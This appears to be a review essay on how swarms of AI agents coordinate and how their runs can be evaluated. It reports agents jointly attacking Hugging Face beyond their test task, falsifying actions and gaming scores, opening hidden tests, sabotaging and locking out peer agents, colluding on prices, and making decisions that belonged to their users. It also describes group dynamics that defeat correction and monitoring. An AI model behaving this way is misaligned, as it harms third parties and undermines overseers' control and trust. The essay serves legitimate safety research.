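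When the page favoured one form and recent edits elsewhere favoured the other, agents followed the page in 72% of 348 cases. As a result, each page was fairly consistent but differed from the others. This is the best evidence that agents were copying, because habits common to all copies of a model would alone have produced much the same wording on every page.

The record includes what agents could have read, but not what they did read. Names also don't correspond exactly to agents, since one agent could rename itself and several could use the same generic name. De Marzo and colleagues report no test scores, so it is unclear whether the shared answers helped.

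Copying also can't explain how a new practice begins, because some agent has to do it first. A timeline by the programmer Willison shows that on 19 June, after a moderator had begun deleting pages, agents started making backups, and one posted a notice telling the others where to look. The timeline also includes a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, after the period that De Marzo and colleagues studied. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had found more sites with similar activity.

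### From requests to projects

The second case is much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cyber-security skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

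The board began when one agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed other agents working at the same time and posted a short message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Questions and requests were very common that evening, but agents soon used more of their messages to share information and ideas. Over the whole period, they posted about 37,400 such messages and 19,300 questions and requests.

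Many of the agents were stuck for the same reason. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the discussion on the board. One general method might have helped every stuck agent, so dozens or even hundreds of agents with different tasks joined the same projects.

In one of the more harmless projects, a question turned into lasting work. Early on 9 July, an agent asked whether any others had seen their working environment crash and restart. Others asked it for details, and it wrote a report. A volunteer then tried to cause a restart deliberately and never reported back, so other agents warned against repeating the test. Some suspected that a lack of memory was causing the restarts, but dropped the idea when others reported counterexamples.

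An agent coordinating several projects then put another agent in charge of the question. By 12 July, yet another agent had built a system that logged restarts automatically. The group had kept the question open for three days and corrected at least one of its own errors, although it seems to have learned only a minor detail of how restarts worked from the logs.

Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved some things that even a long-lived single agent probably couldn't have. But during the period studied, the agents never found the general method they were looking for. Many runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

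### A coordinator that arrived late

The agent that coordinated several projects arrived about ten hours after another agent had founded the board. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer decided to delegate instead of trying to "own everything", and it sent hundreds of assignments.

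While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, compared with an equal share of 0.2% in a group of 500 agents. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. It had no formal authority over the others, but it had the founder's notes and more time than most.

Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment from the coordinator or from an agent further down the chain, though they did not necessarily carry it out. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents that received an assignment could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

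The coordinator revived the group's abandoned attempt to learn how the test would be scored. Another agent had proposed the idea on 9 July, and several tried it, but interest soon faded. The coordinator read their reports, decided that the project was important, put three agents in charge and told them to recruit volunteers. On 11 July, one volunteer obtained part of the information with help from at least half a dozen others.

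However, it was never in charge of the whole board and wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. About 20% of the agents were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed another's discovery and posted the details. The share then rose quickly to over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 hoped to learn about the test's scoring. Most agents therefore seem to have joined because of the news, not because a leader told them to.

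### Mailboxes, holds and vetoes

The agents also developed conventions for using the board. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, a separate place where others could leave it messages, and announced it publicly, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main message list too crowded and created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. It told other agents how to use the mailbox, and one with the same task left it a message about five hours after that.

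A third agent then created a mailbox. Seven minutes later, a fourth inspected it, decided to use the "new convention" and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. This is the first clear case of copying that the investigators found. By 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

Other conventions helped agents avoid interfering with each other. Agents used a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone and a "veto" to block a proposed action. In one case, only one agent was allowed to change a file that its team needed. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't respond, a teammate with a copy hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and restored the file when none came. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

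In another case, an agent asked whether it could email an outside researcher for access to data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent complied. Although the second agent objected to the email, it had itself found ways to break into Hugging Face.

These rules failed when agents didn't have time to respond or ignored them. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. An agent that checked the board every five minutes would have had a 13% chance of seeing the proposal in time. In another run, an agent found that someone had changed its shared work despite a hold. Nothing on the board enforced either rule, so both depended on agents noticing the messages and choosing to comply.

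Agents couldn't be sure who was giving an order either, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, so that others could check whether each message came from the same sender as earlier ones. At least 19 agents did this, sending 429 signed messages by the end of the day. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

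### Giving up a task for the group

Some experiments could crash an agent's run or make it fail its task, while the other agents got the information. Agents in charge of a project often recruited volunteers with little budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told the volunteer it had nothing to lose and could "save hundreds". The volunteer decided to keep its promise, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

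Many agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing, because they believed the test would examine how they had reached their answers. One agent, which still had a very large budget, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Suppose an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By running the experiment, it would give up 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 3. This makes sense only if the agent cares about the others' results or about keeping a promise, since its own score can't improve.

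However, the belief was false, because OpenAI didn't check how agents had reached their answers. These agents may therefore have given up much more than they thought. The agent that had first proposed the scoring project also prepared an experiment, but cancelled it minutes before submitting it because it judged the risk to its task too high.

### Comparison with human crowds

Both cases resemble how people behave in disasters, argues Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*. Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, previously studied how people used social media during a siege and a kidnapping. When normal communication fails, people tend to gather on whatever channel still works, form new groups and make up rules as they go. The evidence for each pattern differs between the two cases:

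| Pattern in human crowds | Wiki | Message board |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering on one channel | Thousands of names on an almost unused site | Over 50 agents within hours, about 1,200 in total |
| Making up rules | Backup pages after deletions began | Mailboxes, holds, vetoes and signatures |
| Leaders emerging | Not documented | A coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments |
| Giving something up for the group | Not documented | Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk |

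The gaps in the wiki column may reflect the record as much as the agents' behaviour. The wiki preserved messages but not reasoning, so it gives little evidence of why agents helped. Most of its agents were also active for only about two hours, which left them little time to lead a project, whereas some agents on the message board ran for days.

The analogy with disasters is loose. The agents hadn't lost their normal means of communication, because OpenAI had never given them one. Simon also started from the behaviour that investigators had found most striking and then looked for human parallels, which makes it easier to find matches. Because both groups came from the same company, the second case doesn't independently confirm the first.

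The comparison is more useful for distinguishing whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are true, and whether it stays within its limits. The agents on the board sometimes coordinated well while acting outside their limits and relying on a false belief about the test. Simon points out that they took this belief from a document and then confirmed it to one another, so their agreement added no evidence. Signatures could show who sent a message, but not whether it was true.

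### Copying, a shared goal or training

Copying explains much of the form coordination took, such as the wording on a wiki page or the spread of mailboxes. It may also have encouraged agents to take part in the attack. One agent that knew the attack was outside its task reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But copying doesn't explain why the first agent asked for help, why others answered, or why agents invented the same things independently. Agents came up with mailboxes twice, and the founder of the main message board didn't know that another group had started a less popular one about five hours earlier. Similar agents in similar situations could be expected to have the same idea.

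A shared goal explains why so much of the discussion concerned tasks that no model had solved. Simon contrasts the two cases with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that gave them no outside task. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that most agents there never returned to their own conversations. However, a shared goal doesn't fully explain why agents helped each other. An agent on the fourth question of the wiki test gained nothing by posting the answer to the second. On the message board, agents rarely traded favours explicitly, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

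A controlled experiment supports treating asking for help as separate from giving it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recreated the start of the message-board case with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half couldn't finish their task because another agent had a key they needed. When a settings file listed a shared board, 11 of these 35 agents posted a request, the first after 62 seconds. When the file instead listed a read-only copy of the board, none of 70 agents posted. A blocked task and a visible shared board were therefore enough to make some agents ask for help, even with a model from a different company.

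But no agent received a key, because none of the 233 agents that held one across the runs opened the board. They could finish their own tasks and had no particular reason to look. On OpenAI's board, the agents that answered requests were often stuck themselves, so they had a reason to keep reading. The models and tasks also differed, so the experiment doesn't show that having a reason to read the board is why OpenAI's agents helped one another.

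Earlier training may explain some of the helping. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with others in certain cases. According to Simon, OpenAI suggests that multi-agent training made its models tend to open unauthorised channels. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the agents' behaviour, because collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry. Training could also explain why agents accepted assignments from a peer, since they may have treated the assignments as ordinary instructions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also discusses persistence, which is valuable in long tasks but can make misaligned behaviour worse. A persistent agent with an impossible task would have more time to find the others.

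The three explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, agents looked for help because they were stuck, training made them more willing to give it, and copying spread the conventions they used. The evidence for the role of training is the weakest, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover it and nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without that training.

The available records can't settle the question. The investigators' transcripts come from agents that used the board, so they don't show how many others could have found it but didn't, or found it and ignored it. Some agents refused to take part, and *Deviant Machines* reports that one of them called the attack "clearly unethical", but the published accounts don't say how common refusal was. The reasons agents wrote down may also not be what caused their behaviour. A direct test would be to give the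 same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without a board, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model, and the investigators were never able to run it.

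## Evaluating the trajectory of the whole system

The message board's investigators had to reconstruct a run after it had gone wrong. Researchers planning a run can decide beforehand what to record, and they need more than the final score. Suppose two teams of agents each lower a model's loss from 0.998 to 0.975 in five days. One team tries several approaches, drops those that fail and combines the rest. In the other, one agent gets a lucky score on the first afternoon, the others copy its script, and most later gains come from rerunning it with new random seeds until the score improves. Although the final scores are identical, the second team's program will probably do worse on new data.

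A good score can also hide damage. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people look for the first mistake in each of 2,518 single-agent runs. Some runs that counted as solved had caused harm along the way. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, cleared the largest directory it could find and deleted the only copy of an experiment. Another made up a result instead of calculating it.

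### Recording a run as a network

To reconstruct what a team did, researchers need a log of the time, author and content of every message, every file that an agent read or wrote, and every experiment and its score. The log should be stored where the agents can't change it. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents had deliberately falsified actions. In the cases they found, the agents did this as small tests. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

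*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) turns such a log into a network of agents and files. A message links one agent to another, a write links an agent to a file, and a read links a file to an agent. Every link has a time, a size and an estimated token use. If one agent saves a crash report and two others open it, the network contains one write followed by two reads. If one of the readers then changes its memory setting, researchers know that it had at least opened the report. A record of messages alone would show no contact between the three agents.

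Destefanis and Aste recorded 1,902 runs on small Python tasks, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the distributed task, each agent held part of one function's specification, and the team had to piece it together. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation. The researchers also varied whether coordination through shared files was optional, required, or forbidden.

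On the distributed task, the number of messages per run rose from 6 with two agents to 71 with eight. But messages per possible sender-recipient pair fell from about three to 1.3, because much of the growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time. On a longer chained task, teams of eight and sixteen both sent about 47 messages, and the larger teams sent most of theirs to everyone at once.

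Teams of eight used 42% fewer output tokens on the distributed task when they had to share information through files. An agent can write a file once for everyone instead of sending the same message to seven teammates. However, the specification had only four parts, so half the agents in these teams held none of it, and those agents sent 62% of the messages. Some of the saving may therefore have come from having too many agents. In teams of four, where every agent could hold a part, the saving was 25%.

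On the chained task, agents already passed their work on through files. Requiring them to do so increased output tokens by 10% in teams of eight. In teams of sixteen, it raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, although every run succeeded with or without the rule.

The network doesn't show why a team failed. In one task with eight chained steps, teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight failed all ten. Every failure involved rounding. One agent was told to pass on the tax unrounded, and the next was told to round everything once at the end. In smaller teams, a single agent had both instructions. The larger teams discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. The network shows that the two steps belonged to different agents, but Destefanis and Aste needed the specification and the transcripts to explain the failure. Across all the runs, the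 network measures explained only about a tenth of the variation in success.

The logs also recorded behaviour that the grades did not reflect. Agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77, although no prompt told them to look for either. Destefanis and Aste then did 244 more runs with decoys in place of these files, and an agent opened the decoy tests in 80% of them. In these runs, file sharing still replaced most direct messages, and naming one agent as coordinator still made no difference to success.

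### Finding the agent and step responsible

When a run fails, researchers can classify the failure or try to find the decision that caused it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a classification called MAST, developed from the records of seven multi-agent frameworks. MAST has 14 types of failure, grouped under system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result. The types include repeating finished steps, withholding information and stopping too early. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators reached 0.88 with each other, and an AI annotator reached 0.77 with the humans.

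Counts of failure types are hard to interpret without successful runs for comparison. If 60% of failed runs contain repeated steps, but so do 55% of successful ones, repetition is probably not the main problem. A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), has this limitation because it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, instead try to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. For example, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a team that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent found the right table at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead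 of six at step 19. The decisive error is the oversight at step 16.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling it, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The table shows how often automatic methods have since found the agent responsible for a failure, and how often they have found the exact step where the error occurred. Each figure is the best result in its test, so the two figures in a row can come from different models or methods.

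| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs, GPT-5.6 and Claude models, 2026 | 67% | 52% |
| Who&When, long logs, GPT-5.6 and Claude models, 2026 | 82% | 39% |
| Who&When, all logs, DeFA, 2026 | 72% | 53% |
| Logs with planted errors, DeFA, 2026 | 85% | 80% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the separate results for short and long logs. Its percentages imply a test of only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones. The 39% would then be 11 of the 28 long logs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to over a half. DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards.

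DeFA's much higher score on planted errors may partly reflect that these errors are easier to spot, so it doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the designers of this second dataset inserted mistakes into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the labels more reliable. But when simply shown the whole log, the same model found the exact step for 70% of the planted errors and only 18% of the original ones.

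Even the original scores can be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor. If most decisive errors come near the start, a method that always picks an early step will score well, so it makes sense to report how much a method improves on that guess. Annotators also sometimes disagree about where the failure occurred. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three annotators chose the same point in 74% of cases.

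These methods also fit a research swarm poorly. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that only one agent acts at a time and that the run clearly fails or succeeds. In a swarm, many agents act at once, and the result may be a slightly better or worse score. Blaming a single agent can be misleading. In the rounding failure, each agent's step was correct, but no agent was responsible for making the steps fit together. For a research run, it may be more useful to restart from a saved point, change one decision and measure how the score changes.

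### Following one agent stage by stage

Dividing a run into stages can be informative even with only one agent. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called TRAJEVAL to 16,758 attempts to resolve software issues. TRAJEVAL compares the files an agent opened, the functions it read and the functions it changed with those in a known correct fix. At each stage, recall is the share of relevant items that the agent reached, and precision is the share of reached items that were relevant.

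Suppose the correct fix changes two functions. An agent that reads ten functions, including both of these, has 100% recall and 20% precision for reading. If it then changes one of the two correct functions and one unrelated function, its recall and precision for editing are both 50%.

On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the more capable models usually found the code that needed changing. With two of the three agent frameworks, 60% to 69% of their failed attempts had changed at least half of the right functions. Kim, Wang and colleagues examined 914 failures of this kind, including some by weaker models. In about 40%, the agent had reached the right code and then overwrote or abandoned its progress. In five cases it had written exactly the reference fix and later destroyed it, and all five passed the tests when the researchers recovered them. Because these agents had already found the right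 code, saving earlier versions would have helped them, but better search would not.

The main weakness can change with the task. On PolyBench, which covers four programming languages, this kind of failure accounted for only 21% to 33% of the same models' failures with one of these frameworks. More often, the agent missed the relevant files or functions.

TRAJEVAL compares each run with a correct solution, so it also gives a low score to a valid fix in a different part of the code. Open research has no correct solution to compare with. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes detectors that can check coding runs without one. For a research team, the stages could be proposing an idea, testing it, posting the result, reading the post and using the idea. Suppose a team tests 150 ideas and finds 20 improvements. Its agents post 18 of them, but other agents open only 6 of those posts and use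 5. This team's main problem is that agents don't read most of each other's posts, and asking for more ideas won't fix it.

### Evaluating an eight-agent, five-day run

Suppose researchers want to know whether a team of eight agents with a forum is a good way to lower the loss over five days. They could compare the team's result with the best result from eight independent agents whose instructions are written for working alone. They could also run a closed-forum team, which has the same instructions as the original team and a forum that looks the same, except that each agent sees only its own posts.

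Comparing the team with independent agents shows whether the team is worth running, and comparing it with a team whose forum is closed isolates the effect of communication. The second comparison can't replace the first, because agents that keep checking for posts that never appear may do worse than agents that know they are alone.

Every arrangement should have the same limits on time, tokens and computing power. If one stops early, the researchers should compare scores at equal token use as well as at the end. They should choose the best of the eight independent programs by its score on the development data, which the agents use during the run, and only then test it on held-out data. If they tested all eight on the held-out data and kept the best, luck would inflate its score.

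One run of each arrangement isn't enough. Destefanis and Aste collected some results twice with the same prompts and model. On the distributed task, the number of messages differed significantly in 13 of 27 comparisons, once by a factor of fifteen. On the chained task, it didn't differ significantly in any comparison. A research task leaves agents at least as much freedom as the distributed task, so large differences between runs are likely.

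If the forum made no difference, a single open-forum run would still beat a single closed-forum run half the time. With three runs of each, the chance that all the open-forum runs would beat all the closed-forum ones is 1 in 20, and with four it is 1 in 70. Repeated runs are expensive, though. The nine agents that Wen and colleagues ran cost about $22.50 an hour each. At that rate, running eight agents for five days would cost about $21,600, and four runs of each of the three arrangements would cost about $260,000.

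Shorter runs would use less compute, but they could favour fast copying. Researchers could also copy the complete state of a team after two days, then continue some copies with the forum open and others with it closed. Because the copies would start from the same point, fewer might be enough, but the comparison would miss any effect of the forum in the first two days.

Researchers also need to track how the variety of the agents' methods changes. Every six hours, they could sort the agents' current experiments into families of methods and calculate the entropy, as Wen and colleagues did. If entropy falls as fast among the independent agents as among those with the open forum, the cause is probably a preference that all copies of the model share. If it falls only with the open forum, the agents are influencing one another, and researchers can check the logs to see whether the agents tested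 the other approaches before abandoning them.

To check whether the gains are real, the researchers should save the best program at regular intervals and test all the saved versions on held-out data after the run. The agents should never see these scores. Suppose the loss has fallen by the following amounts since the start:

| End of day | Improvement on development data | Improvement on held-out data |
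|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

In the last two days of the run, the score that the agents can see improves by another 0.005, while the held-out score gets slightly worse. The agents may be gaming the score, or they may have tried so many small changes that some looked good by chance. Either way, the researchers know that a three-day run would have been just as good, and that they should look closely at what the agents began to do around the third day.

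Finally, the researchers should trace every accepted change back to its origin. The logs show who first proposed it and what that agent had read beforehand. The independent agents show whether it was likely to turn up without any communication. Removing the change from the final program and training again shows how much it contributes. The results for three changes might look like this:

| Accepted change | Origin | Independent agents that also found it | Rise in held-out loss without it |
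|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler start to the learning rate | One agent, before reading any posts | 6 of 8 | 0.004 |
| Larger batch with a new memory setting | One agent, after reading another's crash report | 0 of 8 | 0.005 |
| Different random seed | One agent, after 40 attempts | 0 of 8 | 0.000 |

Only the larger batch is good evidence that the forum helped, because most agents would have found the gentler start anyway and the new seed contributed nothing. An agent may also open a post without being influenced by it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each important message changed what its reader did. These ratings can help identify messages worth checking, but closing the forum is a stronger test of influence.

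### Whether outcome scores are enough

Measuring the process may seem unnecessary when research has a reliable automatic score. If the best program does well on data no agent has seen, it arguably doesn't matter how the team found it. Measuring the process can also tempt designers to prescribe it. Wen and colleagues' agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none, and compulsory files nearly doubled the token use of Destefanis and Aste's teams of sixteen without improving their success. Process scores can also penalise good work. TRAJEVAL, for example, marks an agent down for an unusual but valid fix. If agents were rewarded for variety, they could earn the reward by proposing many different useless experiments.

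These are good reasons not to turn process measures into rules or rewards, but researchers can record a run without telling the agents how to work. Outcome scores are also only as reliable as the grader. If a computer can check a mathematical proof completely, passing that check is enough to show that the proof is correct. But most research scores depend on a limited set of data, and agents often find ways to raise them that the designers didn't foresee. Even a perfect score for the final program wouldn't show whether an agent had deleted someone else's work, or whether the team did better than independent agents would have.

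Information about the process can also improve outcomes directly. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in an agent's record, then used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. Without any change to the agents, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software bugs and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis. Part of the gain comes from having several attempts to choose from, but Scout also chose better than much larger models did.

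### Using AI to read the transcripts

Long runs take people too long to read in full. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, and many of the transcripts from the message-board case were several times as long. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. The agents analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million board entries over six days, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators couldn't fully check.

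The readers made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one described an agent's malicious code change without making clear that the harmless-looking description of the change was deceptive. An early search for deception missed all the falsified actions, and a later search designed to find them still missed some. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also couldn't rule out that the readers had lied, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

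The AI readers did better on some tasks. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and asked a reader to find the exact action that produced each one. It succeeded for 93 and identified the likely author of six more. These answers are fairly easy to check because a person can look up the action. Judging why an agent did something is harder. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same information and definitions. On Rahman and colleagues' long runs, the best of six large models found the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs.

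Choosing the right transcripts matters as much as reading them well. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts selected for signs of the attack, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered the falsified actions and worked out how the large projects had developed only once they had the final set, which contained over 90%.

When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can also outnumber real cases. Suppose the eight agents run 2,000 experiments and game the score in 40 of them. An AI reader that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the honest experiments will report 36 real cases and 98 false alarms, so nearly three quarters of its reports will be wrong. In the message-board case, a search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.

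For the five-day run, people should therefore check every flagged experiment that could change the conclusion, along with a random sample of those the reader did not flag. The researchers could also plant known cases of gaming in copies of the transcripts to measure how many the reader misses. It may help to use a different model for the reader than for the agents, since it is less likely to share their blind spots.

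## Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group

Developers mostly test a model's safety one agent at a time. That would be enough for swarms if agents that behave well alone also behaved well together, but people disagree about how far this is true.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. In one incident, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. No subtask gave an agent much reason to refuse, and Anthropic's monitoring systems failed to recognise the divided work as harmful.

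Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. Suppose two agents always stop when a person tells them to, but each has instructions to restart a teammate that has stopped. If someone stops one and then the other, the second will have already restarted the first.

The rival view is that better individual judgement would remove most of the problem. A forum commenter argues in *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* that every agent in the attack on Hugging Face cared more about reaching its goal than about obeying the law or avoiding damage, so no group dynamic is needed to explain what happened. Anderson concedes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. But some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason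 to continue, which an agent working alone couldn't have done.

The two views make different predictions. If only individual judgement matters, replacing the model with a better one should eliminate a group's failures, and tests of single agents should show which models are better. If the group has a separate effect, some failures should remain even when no agent does anything that looks wrong by itself.

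### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate, like the pairs of coding agents that broke each other's features. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, for example by fixing prices.

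Better judgement may help with some of these more than others. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't settle disputes between the users. An agent that always does what its user wants can still conflict with another agent if their users want incompatible things.

The remedies can also work against each other. An agent that readily agrees with its peers will get into fewer conflicts, but it may be easier to draw into a cartel. Distrusting its peers makes an agent harder to recruit for something harmful but more likely to treat an accident as an attack. Whether cooperation counts as collusion also depends on the setting, since sharing answers is part of the job in a research team but is cheating in an exam.

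### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic studied conflict by giving three copies of a model incompatible instructions. Each agent had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared server, in a different programming language. At first, no agent knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each group for four hours.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, sometimes disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

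- **Force:** one agent ended the dispute by locking the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to take part any further.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, for example by standing down.
- **Not settled:** the dispute was still going on at the end.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked for a person to intervene.

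This is good evidence that individual judgement matters, because only the model changed. Anthropic suspects that the older models did badly because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. An agent that considered why another agent kept undoing its work might have guessed that the other had different instructions.

However, the truce rate doesn't show what the agents did before the truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. On a real server, the lockout could already have interrupted a service or destroyed someone's work. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, so they can make a conflict worse before their judgement leads them to end it.

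The ability to make peace also does not simply increase with capability. A reader's commentary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, points out that Sonnet 5 had the second-highest truce rate, ahead of Mythos Preview, which belongs to a more capable class of model.

A truce may not be what the users wanted, either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The others lost and stopped following their users' instructions. The agents settled the dispute peacefully, but they made a decision that belonged to their users.

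Developers could measure part of this without a group of agents. They could put one live agent on the server with two simple programs that keep undoing its changes, then record whether it investigates, asks for help or retaliates. This would be cheaper than running three agents, and every model would face the same provocation. But the test wouldn't show how a conflict escalates when agents retaliate against each other.

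### Sellers that matched each other's prices

In another Anthropic experiment, groups of three to eight agents competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

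The game is a version of Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. In the textbook version, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. If four sellers each pay 10 per unit, charge 15 and divide 100 buyers equally, each earns 25 × 5 = 125 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all the buyers and earns 499 per round until the others respond. If they cut their prices to 10 permanently, it earns nothing more.

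Keeping the price at 15 for four rounds earns 500, slightly more than the single windfall. Sellers that expect the game to last at least four rounds therefore have a reason not to undercut each other, even if they never exchange a message. With *n* sellers, the threshold is about *n* rounds. Each seller only has to see the others' prices and anticipate their response, so closing the private channel may not be enough to stop them from keeping prices high.

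Matching prices don't prove collusion, though. Strong competition would also push all the sellers towards one price, just above 10, and copies of the same model might choose identical prices anyway. Collusion would keep the common price further above cost than competition would, but Anthropic's account doesn't include the gap between price and cost for the groups without a private channel.

If the agents did keep prices high, the result supports testing agents in groups. Checking a competitor's price and matching it is ordinary behaviour for a shop, and these agents had instructions to maximise profit. A monitor reading one agent's transcript might find nothing wrong, although buyers would be paying too much. Better judgement could stop an agent from agreeing to a minimum price in a private message, but it is less clear what a well-behaved seller should do when it can see that a price cut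 will start a price war.

Training can change how often agents collude. Anderson reports that Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. It left that training and some business-specific training out of Opus 4.8, which no longer showed the behaviour in the test.

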